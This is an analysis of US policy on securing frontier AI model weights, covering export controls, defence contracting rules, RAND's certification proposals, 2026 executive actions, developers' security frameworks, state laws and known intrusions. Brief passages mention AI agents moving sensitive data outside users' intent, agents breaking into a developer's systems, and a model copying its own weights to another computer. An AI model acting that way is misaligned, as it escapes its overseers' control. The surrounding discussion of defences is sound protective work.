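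New export controls came into force on 19 November 2026. They restored earlier licence requirements for advanced chips, added five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, and restricted data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In December, an investment newsletter reported that BIS had formally repealed the diffusion rule and exempted American companies in five countries (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). The two sources probably describe the same measure, because Morrison Foerster mentioned a similar exemption for the five added countries.

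The BIS (2026) announcement described the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around chip controls through remote access, and did not mention model weights. Chip controls can make stolen weights harder to use but not harder to steal. Nothing in these accounts suggests that BIS replaced the storage conditions.

### Data centres on federal land

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, on AI infrastructure, on 14 January 2025. It required the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites where private companies could build very large AI data centres at their own expense. Companies that won a site would have to follow suitable standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, and the order named model weights among the property they had to protect. The Commerce Department would identify the standards through NIST. Companies would also have to work with NIST's AI center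 to evaluate the national security risks of models developed at the sites.

These terms were better designed than the export conditions in one respect, because they would have covered sites inside the United States, where American developers are likely to train their most valuable models. The government, as landlord, can also set terms before construction begins, when some of the strongest protections, such as walls that block radio signals, cost much less to include than they would to add later.

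The order specified the kinds of security a site needed, but not the level of protection or which attackers the site had to keep out, so the strength of the terms would have depended on the standards NIST chose.

Trump revoked the order in July 2025 when he signed another to speed up permits for data centres. The new order still offered federal land to developers but dropped the terms on protecting weights. The departments could still write security terms into individual leases, but a company would have a strong argument against unusually strict terms if a competitor had obtained a site without them.

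### The Pentagon's framework for contractors

The security condition that remains in law applies to defence contracts. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, became law on 18 December 2025 and requires the defence secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems that the Pentagon acquires. The secretary must then amend the department's purchasing rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework.

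Congress requires the framework to address dangers including insiders, counterfeit parts, deliberately corrupted training data, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data. The framework must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

Covered technology includes a system's weights, source code, training data and details of the methods used to develop it. The duties apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such a system under an agreement with the Pentagon.

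Security must be proportional to the national security risk if someone steals or tampers with the technology. The strictest requirements, which apply to the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to what national security systems receive. That is a high standard for a commercial developer, although the word "similar" gives the Pentagon a lot of discretion.

The secretary must, as far as possible, draw on NIST's SP 800 series, which includes SP 800-53, and build on the Pentagon's existing frameworks. One of these is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme for assessing whether contractors adequately protect sensitive government information. Using CMMC would give the secretary's framework a ready-made way to check compliance. But CMMC is mainly meant to protect information that the government shares with contractors, whereas a frontier developer owns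 its weights and its researchers use them constantly, so assessors would need new skills as well as a longer checklist.

Congress also told the secretary to weigh the benefits of each requirement against its costs, including slower AI development. A contractor could use this to argue against almost any demanding control, and the Pentagon could use it to defend an expensive control on the most dangerous systems, because the law requires the framework to prioritise them.

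The law sets no date for finishing the framework or putting it into contracts. It gave the secretary 180 days to update Congress on progress, a deadline that Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) calculated as 16 June 2026. The law firm noted that CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and reached final form only in autumn 2025. If the AI framework took as long, contractors would not face the finished rules until about 2031.

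The June update was for the congressional defence committees, so the public may not learn how far the Pentagon has got. One hint that the work was at an early stage is the neighbouring section 1512, which orders a review of how the department secures AI and where the gaps are. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article published in the Washington Examiner in August, noted that the findings were due at the end of that month. A department still identifying gaps in August was probably not close to finishing detailed rules for contractors.

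The advocacy group ARI, which lobbied for section 1513, argued that the section would give suppliers a market incentive to design secure products and guard against model theft. Crowell thought that the Pentagon's buying power might create a de facto standard for the wider industry. This is plausible for a developer that sells the same model to everyone. Guarding the Pentagon's copy would achieve little if the company kept the same weights on a poorly protected server, and running two security systems might cost more than applying the better one everywhere.

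As in the Romney bill, the act's most important gap concerns models still in internal use. Its definition covers a system "acquired by the Department of Defense" and its components, so a contractor could argue that an unreleased model is not covered.

### RAND's authorisation for federal use

Mitch and colleagues proposed extending the same approach to civilian agencies, and their plan would not need an act of Congress. The White House budget office would issue a policy requiring secure development of the AI models that agencies use. A new clause in federal purchasing rules would put that policy into contracts, and a new branch of FedRAMP would set the requirements and authorise developers.

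The new office would assign each use of a model to one of three tiers, based on the sensitivity of the data and the harm to the government if somebody compromised the model during development.

| Tier | Possible harm | Example of data | RAND security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Moderate | Personnel or financial records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Serious | Law enforcement or infrastructure security | SL4 |
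| High | Severe or catastrophic | Secret and top-secret intelligence | SL5 |

The developer would write a security plan and hire an accredited assessor to test its defences. If the office was satisfied, it would grant an authorisation lasting perhaps two years. During that time the developer would scan regularly for weaknesses, report security incidents, undergo audits and be reassessed after any major change to the model. If the developer failed to fix a problem, it could lose its authorisation, and the office could warn other agencies that used the developer's models.

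Agencies can already use several frontier models through approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues noted that a developer can sell through this route without applying the full set of controls to its own development systems. Authorising the developer as well as the cloud service would close this loophole by covering those systems.

The tiers are less convincing as protection against theft, because they depend on how an agency uses a model, while the danger of a stolen model depends on what it can do. A model capable of helping terrorists make a pathogen would fall into the low tier if an agency used it only to sort job applications, and SL1 might be enough. The researchers designed the scheme mainly to ensure that agencies can trust the models they use, and the tiers make sense for that purpose. To protect the public as well, the office could set the tier by the sensitivity of the use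 or the danger of the model, whichever is higher.

The high tier calls for SL5, which companies may not be able to reach before 2028 or 2029. If the office applied the tier strictly, intelligence agencies could not use any frontier model on secret data until companies reached SL5. The agencies would probably demand exceptions, and exempting the most sensitive users would make the standard hard to enforce on anyone else.

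### Companies that decline

A developer can avoid all of these conditions by giving up the benefit. Mitch and colleagues recognised this limit and rated their scheme medium for security, likely compliance and burden on industry. They also recognised that the terms can only be so strict before developers may stop seeking government work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes $100 million a year in profit from federal contracts before any extra security costs. It would accept security terms that cost $60 million a year to meet. If stricter terms raised that cost to $150 million, the company would do better to give up the contracts, even if those terms prevented $1 billion a year in expected harm to other people. The government would then lose both the model and the protection. The value of the contracts to the company therefore limits how much security the government can require,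 and that value has little to do with how much damage a theft would cause.

The export rule was even easier to avoid. BIS placed no new restrictions on foreign customers who used a model through an application or a query interface. An American developer could therefore keep its weights in the United States and serve much of the world from there without meeting the storage conditions. Storing the weights in a London data centre would have required an annual outside assessment, but storing the same weights in California would not. Since a thief needs only one copy, strict rules for copies abroad would have done little to protect a company that secured its domestic copy poorly.

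Under the diffusion rule, data-centre operators outside the partner countries could apply for "validated" status, which came with similar security conditions and a far larger supply of advanced chips. By 2027, one validated company could have installed more than six times as much computing power in a country as the rule's standard allocation for that entire country. An operator that wanted to build at that scale had little choice but to accept the terms. This approach works best when the government controls something a company cannot get elsewhere. Federal sites give it less leverage because a developer can usually buy private land for a data centre.

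The companies with the weakest security may be the most likely to decline these contracts, because they would have to spend the most to qualify. A careful developer might already meet most of the requirements and win the contract at little extra cost. The conditions could therefore raise standards among companies that were already fairly secure, while thieves could still target a capable competitor that had never applied.

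## Partnership and industry certification instead of a federal rule

Contract terms bind only companies that want a contract. Current federal policy on protecting weights is even less demanding, since agencies offer help to willing companies and require nothing of the rest. RAND has described two voluntary ways to organise security, one run by the industry and one run jointly by companies and agencies. There is a serious argument that such arrangements would protect weights better than a compulsory baseline.

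### The case against a compulsory baseline

Security rules can go out of date while an agency is still writing them. In October 2026 the NSA and other agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intent, for example by moving sensitive data to an unauthorised system. A regulation drafted two years earlier to stop human thieves might easily have missed such incidents. To cover them, a regulator would normally have to propose a change, collect comments and issue a new rule, while the agencies could publish their advice without those steps.

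Compliance also takes up the time of people who would otherwise be defending the weights. If a standard had 400 controls, about as many as FedRAMP's strictest level, and documenting each one for an assessor took two working days a year, the total would be 800 days, or nearly four full-time jobs. That is about 1% of the security staff at a developer with 400 of them, but almost a fifth at a developer with 20.

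The two-day figure is invented. Some of the paperwork would be useful, because a team that has to document a control may discover that it isn't working. But much of the cost depends on the length of the list rather than the size of the company, which favors the largest developers.

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has made a similar complaint about state laws. He warned that a patchwork of them would drain resources that companies should spend on safety research, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But OpenAI proposed a single national standard, so this is an argument against overlapping rules, not against a national one.

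Agencies also know things that companies can't find out themselves, such as which foreign intelligence unit is trying to recruit a developer's engineers. Mitch and colleagues at RAND interviewed experts about which security controls AI companies found hardest and where the government could offer something unique. Intelligence and technical expertise were their two leading examples. An agency that assigns experts to inspections has fewer available for this work. A company may also be more willing to tell a partner about a suspected break-in than to tell a regulator that could fine it.

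Critics also worry about political abuse. Writing about approval of models before release, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that a regulatory choke point would inevitably become a political tool for later administrations. A rule about locks and access logs would give officials less leverage, but a regulator that could suspend a company over its security would have much the same power.

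These are good reasons to avoid a long, uniform list of controls for every AI company. They are less persuasive against a short rule that covers only the few developers with the most dangerous models, because most of those developers have large security teams. Agencies can also share intelligence with companies they regulate. The candour problem is harder to solve, although a law could protect companies that report a break-in promptly.

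### Models with public weights

Rules designed to keep weights secret are a poor fit for developers who publish them. These developers could have to pay for vaults, staff vetting and access logs to protect files they plan to release. 高 reported that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed early restrictions on models themselves. They argued that open models increase competition and strengthen cyber defence, and that restrictions would leave the market to a few companies with closed models.

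A rule can exempt published weights, as the 2025 export rule did. This answers most of the objection, but the drafters have to decide when the exemption begins. Weights that a developer plans to publish are still secret until it does, and a thief could take them before the developer has finished the tests that might lead it not to publish. The exemption should therefore begin on the day of publication, with lighter duties before then if the model is unlikely to be dangerous.

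An exemption also makes publishing more attractive, because a company facing a $50 million security bill could avoid it by releasing the weights. For a dangerous model, that would be worse than a theft, since every criminal group could then download a copy. A security baseline cannot solve this problem, so the government would need a separate policy on whether companies may publish such models.

### The 2025 Action Plan and the 2026 order

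The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a later memorandum lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. Under infrastructure, the plan recommended new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including its AI center, would lead the work in collaboration with industry.

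These data centres were for military and intelligence use, and the plan called for them to resist attacks by the most capable foreign states, which is roughly the aim of RAND's SL5. The standards would not bind a company training a commercial model in its own building, though the company might be able to copy the design. The plan separately recommended that agencies help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insiders.

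Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The departments had to consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, but did not have to give it a leading role.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model." The developer can also help choose the trusted partners that receive the model after the government has had early access for up to 30 days. The order's security requirements apply only to that government access, so a developer could participate fully while keeping its own copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

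The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate fixes. This could make weights somewhat safer, because thieves exploit unpatched software, but joining is also voluntary for companies.

The bar on licensing is narrow. Under it, the order's section on frontier models cannot be read as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop, publish, release or distribute a model. The bar doesn't cover a rule that two people must approve any copying of weights, because such a rule is not a permit to develop or release a model. It also doesn't limit Congress, or an agency acting under another law. Just Security, a legal website, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing anyway without existing statutory authority or a new law.

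Ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to place controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the new arrangements voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the political right.

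If they are right, companies have less freedom to refuse a partnership than the order suggests. But the government used this pressure to control who could use the models, and neither think tank described any demand that the developers protect their weights better.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argued that the order nevertheless provides a government benchmark for when a model has become dangerous, which is part of what a mandatory system would need. A later law could use that benchmark to decide which weights need stronger protection. The law would also need other benchmarks, because this one measures only cyber capabilities and could miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens.

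### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August 2026 that the framework was complete. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to an official, discussions with industry had begun and the administration was talking to many more companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had commented on a draft. More than ten companies attended a meeting at the White House on 4 August. According to 高, participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the text may not have been final.

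People briefed on those meetings gave Axios' *Scoop* (2026) the best public account of the framework. They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Many companies with less advanced systems appeared likely to be left out.

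The sources also described three protections for models during the 30-day government review:

- limits on which employees can access a model
- storage in a high-security environment
- detailed logs of who has accessed it

These controls are sensible, and RAND's lists include similar ones. As described, though, they cover only the review. The order asks for "access", which a developer could provide through an interface without handing over any files. But the reference to storage suggests that the government might hold copies of some models. The controls would then protect extra copies that the review had created.

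Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes sense for testing, because an early version may behave differently from the finished product. But the review and its controls would then begin only after a developer's staff had been using the model internally, perhaps for months.

The government has not let outsiders check any of this. Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order classified the cyber benchmark but not the framework. The framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework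 covers. There is no sign that the White House has released it since.

The exact thresholds could reasonably be kept secret, because an adversary could learn from them which models the NSA considers most dangerous. Hiding ordinary rules on storage and access is much harder to justify, because NIST and the NSA already publish similar advice and developers outside the process cannot follow a standard they have not seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the text, and that open-source developers, whom the administration had exempted from the framework, had largely missed the preview.

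### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump signed a second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026. It is mainly about getting military and intelligence agencies to use more AI, but three of its provisions are relevant to model theft. Although it never mentions weights, its definition of AI security covers the confidentiality of AI systems "from design through deployment", which is broad enough to include them.

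| Section | What agencies must produce | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 4(c) | Partnerships to help secure the most advanced American AI | The agencies; companies can decline |
| 5(e) | A joint strategy, with guidance that sets baseline AI security practices | Defence, intelligence and other agencies with a national security role |
| 5(f) | Standard testing methods, including ways to verify that high-security AI systems conform to requirements | The Defense Department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence, who must write them |

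Section 4(c), the most useful to developers, directs the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The agencies may share threat intelligence, run joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems, and help vet staff. They may also help secure data centres, support research that companies cannot undertake alone, and offer technical support similar to what military suppliers receive.

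This list addresses several of the problems that the SL5 Task Force could not solve. Agencies can check job applicants against intelligence files, for instance, and joint research could help with hardware that no company sells yet. But the word "may" makes the listed activities optional, so an agency could hold a few briefings and claim to have established a partnership. The memorandum also provides no money and makes all the work subject to available funds.

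The partnerships are also meant to counter malicious distillation, which requires different defences from weight theft, so the agencies will have to divide their effort.

Section 5(e) of the memorandum comes closest to a federal security baseline. Its stated purpose is to protect "America's most critical AI systems", many of which belong to private companies. But the baseline applies to the "national security enterprise", which the memorandum defines as the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems or have a national security role. Having a dangerous model does not by itself make a frontier developer part of that enterprise.

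Section 5(f) would help anyone checking compliance, because a baseline is hard to enforce without an agreed way to test for it. The methods could be useful well beyond the government, but officials may classify some of them, and the memorandum does not require private developers to take the tests.

The memorandum could still affect developers that sell to the government. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expected its principles to become requirements in government contracts. These principles include rigorous measures to keep AI systems appropriately confidential. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. An agency could use this provision against a contractor that kept losing control of its models, but the memorandum does not specify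 how much security is enough.

All three provisions had a 120-day deadline, which fell on 3 October 2026. The agencies do not appear to have published the baseline practices or the testing methods, or announced the partnerships, by early December. They may still have met the deadline, because officials had to send the strategy and the methods to the White House for review before publication, and companies may prefer not to disclose a partnership with an intelligence agency. The NSA's guidance of 20 October deals with AI agents that get out of control and is not the baseline that section 5(e) ordered.

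The memorandum also rescinded Biden's memorandum of October 2024, which had favoured NIST's AI center as the main contact for AI companies. Section 4(c) instead gives the NSA's AI Security Center a central role in the new partnerships and does not mention NIST. This is a reasonable choice for defending against foreign spies, because the NSA knows them far better than NIST does, but the NSA is also much more secretive.

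### The playbook from the NSA

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which members of Congress proposed in June 2025, called for the same NSA center to write a security playbook. The bill asked the agency to identify weaknesses in advanced AI data centres and at the companies that build the models, and to work out which parts of a system, such as the weights, would help a thief most. It also asked for ways to detect, prevent and respond to attacks, and for an analysis of which levels of security would need substantial help from the government.

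The last item is the most valuable because an official analysis could establish what help companies would need to reach SL5. A playbook could also describe foreign operations that no company or think tank has seen.

The NSA does not appear to have released a playbook as of early December 2026, and it might limit the most useful parts to people with security clearances. If the agency finishes one, it would be a natural starting point for the baseline practices in section 5(e), and a contracting agency or a regulator could later make parts of it mandatory.

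### Certification run by the industry

Mitch and colleagues described a system in which developers would certify one another's security through a new organisation, the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow its rules.

Committees would write the standards, oversee compliance and settle disputes. A developer would register its model and submit a self-assessment, and an outside assessor would then audit its security. If a committee approved the results, the developer would appear in a public registry. It would still have to report security incidents, scan regularly for weaknesses and undergo further audits. A developer that fell short would first get a plan for fixing the problem, and could later lose its certification.

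Partnership and industry certification would give developers a common standard, which they currently lack. The RAND researchers noted that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on various standards, including SP 800-53, RAND's levels and general information security standards. A customer can't easily tell from these frameworks which company's weights are safest. Developers would also help write the requirements, which should make them workable, and companies may take them more seriously than rules imposed on them.

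The researchers nevertheless rated the system medium-low for both security and likely compliance. Of their three certification and enforcement schemes, it gave companies the weakest incentives to join, because a company that stayed out would risk little more than its reputation. The organisation might have to keep its standards lenient to attract members.

In a hypothetical example, the strictest levels that five developers would accept are SL4, SL3, SL3, SL2 and SL2. A standard that all five will sign cannot go above SL2, which does not cover insiders. If the organisation insists on SL3, two developers will not sign, and a thief can target them instead. If the five models are similarly capable, the public may gain little from the better security at the other three.

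The payment card industry shows how a private standard can work. Its security rules apply to businesses that handle card data, and a business that ignores them risks losing the ability to take cards. Nobody has equivalent power over frontier AI developers. Cloud providers, insurers or large customers could insist on certification, but a leading developer might have enough bargaining power to refuse, and some developers own their cloud services.

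In the electricity industry, an industry body writes security standards and a federal regulator can make them mandatory. Google has proposed a looser arrangement for AI. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, reportedly wanted an independent organisation, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. Federal supervision would make it harder for members to weaken the checks, but a developer could still decline an audit.

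### Voluntary collaboration

Under the lightest of RAND's four models, companies would regulate themselves, with no certification or common obligations, and the government would help with particular problems. Mitch and colleagues suggested that agencies contribute to security standards, exchange intelligence with developers, and give them access to government penetration testing and staff vetting.

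This is very close to the list in section 4(c), so the memorandum amounts to a partial trial of RAND's model. The model's greatest advantage is speed, because agencies can begin with one company and one problem. It also places no demands on developers that decline to take part, so the researchers gave it their best rating for limiting the burden on industry.

The researchers rated partnership low for both security and likely compliance. It would improve security only in the areas where the government offered help and only at companies that accepted it, leaving other improvements to market forces. The researchers expected this to make practices uneven across the industry. Whether market forces are strong enough is disputed, but RAND's case studies give some reason to doubt it. The bodies that set up security regimes in other high-risk industries, including those run by industry, did so because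 they believed the market alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

Collaboration also depends on the government being a capable and consistent partner. In August 2026, 高 reported, the White House still had no single department or official in charge of dealing with AI companies. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's engagement with AI firms, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. This could fix the problem, but Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that CISA had no visible role in it. CISA's main work with private companies is this kind of advice and support, so leaving it out would waste experience that the task force needs.

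Voluntary help, however good, can't ensure that a developer fixes its security problems. If a government team breaks into a developer's network and reaches the weights, it can explain how it got in and recommend repairs, but the company decides whether and when to make them.

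## Whether developers need a federal baseline and what it could stop

A federal baseline is worth having if developers would otherwise protect their weights too weakly and if it could stop the thieves who matter most. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published security plans that give a rough idea of how much developers need a baseline.

### What the leading developers promise

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends stronger security for more capable models. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for a model that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. Google added this level to RAND's scale by combining SL2 with measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups, such as a dedicated insider-risk team and testers who imitate sophisticated hackers. The framework recommends level 3 once Google's models have substantially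 accelerated AI development, and level 4 once they can replace any of its teams of AI researchers at about the same cost.

The recommended security for a model that is very good at cyberattacks is therefore not designed to keep out foreign intelligence services. Google accepts that states might want such a model, but argues that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage from a theft, and that higher security would hold back too much innovation. For models that could help with weapons, it argues that the people they would help most have few or moderate resources and probably could not carry out a sophisticated theft. The weakness in this argument is that the thief and the user can be different people. A capable criminal group could steal the weights and sell them to a less capable one.

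Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not RAND's lists of controls. It can accept a lower level if its security at least matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, none would have to exceed the current industry norm. Google says its actual security may commonly exceed these minimums. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, welcomed the new level but objected that Google still relied on its own judgment, with limited external accountability.

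Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without security that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic reduced its commitments, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

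The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July still separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. For the industry, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. It won't commit to that standard unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It promises to delay a highly capable model if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Other commitments are meant to keep it in line with its industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

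OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists security controls, including encryption, multifactor authentication, approval by more than one person, detailed logs, staff screening and default limits on outgoing data. Outside auditors check the company against general information security standards. The framework does not set a security level or name a class of attacker that these controls should stop.

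OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to the highest threshold, "Critical". In August 2026 OpenAI could no longer rule out that its Astra model had reached that threshold for cyber capabilities. It introduced stricter controls, including stronger protection and encryption for weights, SecurityBrief Asia reported. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. The company therefore seems to have been working out some of the protections after it had the model that needed them.

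Google and Anthropic both argue that the most expensive protections make sense only if all frontier developers adopt them. Google says this specifically about security level 4 (SL4). This is some of the best evidence for a federal baseline, because it comes from companies that would have to follow one. The argument is also convenient for a company that would rather not pay for SL4, but the company could no longer use it if a binding rule required every frontier developer to comply.

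### How secure the developers are now

None of the three companies' plans includes an independent finding of which RAND level the company has reached. In May 2025 Thiergart, who works with the companies, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. This was a personal estimate and is now a year and a half old.

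If most leading developers are still roughly at SL2, a baseline at that level would change little for them. It would mainly affect developers with weaker security, and that effect could be considerable because a thief can choose the weakest of several similar targets. A baseline at SL4 would require security that few if any developers had achieved.

Anthropic has published the most about its progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, says the company hopes its weights will remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" but cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, months before that deadline. That is one of the points at which it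 recommends SL4 for the industry.

Anthropic's work on isolated networks shows what a developer will do without a rule. In May 2026 the company doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years, and it postponed the project's first phase so that staff could work on more general improvements. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow down its staff, but the prototypes lacked matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

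This is progress, and moving people to the more urgent work may have been the right decision. But Anthropic set the goal, changed the date and judged the result itself. A federal standard with a deadline would have made it harder to delay, whether or not the delay was wise.

### Security duties in state law

Some states have already made weight security a legal duty. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

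OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also its framework under SB 53, so the law can hold the company to the controls listed there. But SB 53 does not prescribe any of those controls or ensure that a developer's commitments are adequate. A developer that wanted to weaken its security could revise its framework, publish the new version with its reasons, and remain in compliance.

California's reporting rule is also badly suited to theft. Unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model might not have to report the theft under this provision until somebody was hurt.

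New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The version legislators passed in June called for "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access, including by sophisticated actors. Developers would have had to plan for more than amateurs, but "sophisticated" could mean anything from a criminal gang to the most capable foreign state.

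Illinois followed with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027. According to Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, the Act requires covered developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. This is a stronger duty than describing safeguards, but a company would need far more detail to know whether it had done enough.

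GovAI noted that the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California and New York, which helps explain why the states left so much to developers. A federal standard could fill that gap by specifying which attackers a "reasonable" level of security has to stop. State regulators and courts could use it even if Congress never made it binding.

### Intrusions and insiders

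The known incidents at AI developers show weaknesses in the companies' broader security but are poor evidence of how well the weights themselves are protected.

In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to break into Anthropic's business systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agents got in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

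The incident shows that outsiders could quickly enter part of a leading developer's network, and that AI agents could carry out much of the intrusion. How hard it would have been to reach the model weights from there remains unclear. A company with well-designed security keeps the weights on separate systems because intruders sometimes get into other software, such as the sales department's.

It also shows why a baseline should cover more than the storage of weights. A thief who reads internal messages can learn which engineers have access, what tools they use and who might be open to bribery. In response to this kind of work, OpenAI announced on 2 November that Cathedral's researchers would help test its defences. This supports voluntary action, although OpenAI alone will decide what to do about any weaknesses the researchers find.

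In the other October case, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on the 9th for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). The Chinese news outlet Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. Even if the accusation is true, the case would be evidence of the danger from insiders but would not show whether one could copy a model.

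Thiergart cited an older case with a larger known loss, in which a Google engineer left with more than 500 documents about chip design. The case became public in 2024 and also involved documents rather than weights.

This pattern has two possible explanations. Weights may be better protected than documents and business software, and their size makes them harder to move. Or victims may not notice thefts of weights, or may not disclose them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foreign states had stolen weights three times and that each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that outsiders would have heard of none of them is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The absence of publicly known thefts is therefore compatible with several successful thefts as well as with none, so it cannot settle whether developers need a baseline.

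### Which thieves a baseline could stop

A baseline would work best against criminals and insiders. The necessary controls are mostly familiar, such as separating the weights from office systems and requiring two people to approve any copying. Many leading developers already use some of them. A federal rule at SL3 would extend these controls to companies that have neglected them and stop companies from removing them when they became inconvenient.

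Foreign states are harder to stop. Blocking their standard operations takes SL4, and blocking their top-priority ones takes SL5, which companies may not be able to reach before 2028 or 2029. Companies could not comply with a rule that required SL5 immediately, but a rule that required only SL3 would leave the most serious threat mostly in place. The sensible course is to require SL3 soon and set later deadlines for SL4, with government help. This would make theft slower and more expensive, though it would not keep out every intelligence service.

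A baseline could also help stop a model from copying its own weights to another computer. Google counts this protection among the benefits of stronger security. It acknowledges that RAND did not design its security levels for this case, but uses them as the most helpful reference available. Some controls should work against both human spies and AI agents, because a physical limit on outgoing data slows down both equally, though background checks and interviews only work on people.

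### Stolen know-how

A company can lose much of its lead even if its model weights are never stolen, because a competitor could obtain its techniques for training models more efficiently. Those techniques may be worth as much to the competitor as the finished model, since it can use them to build the next one.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND cited evidence that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. Two years contain three such periods, so a developer with two years' worth of these improvements would need one-eighth of the computing power:

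½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

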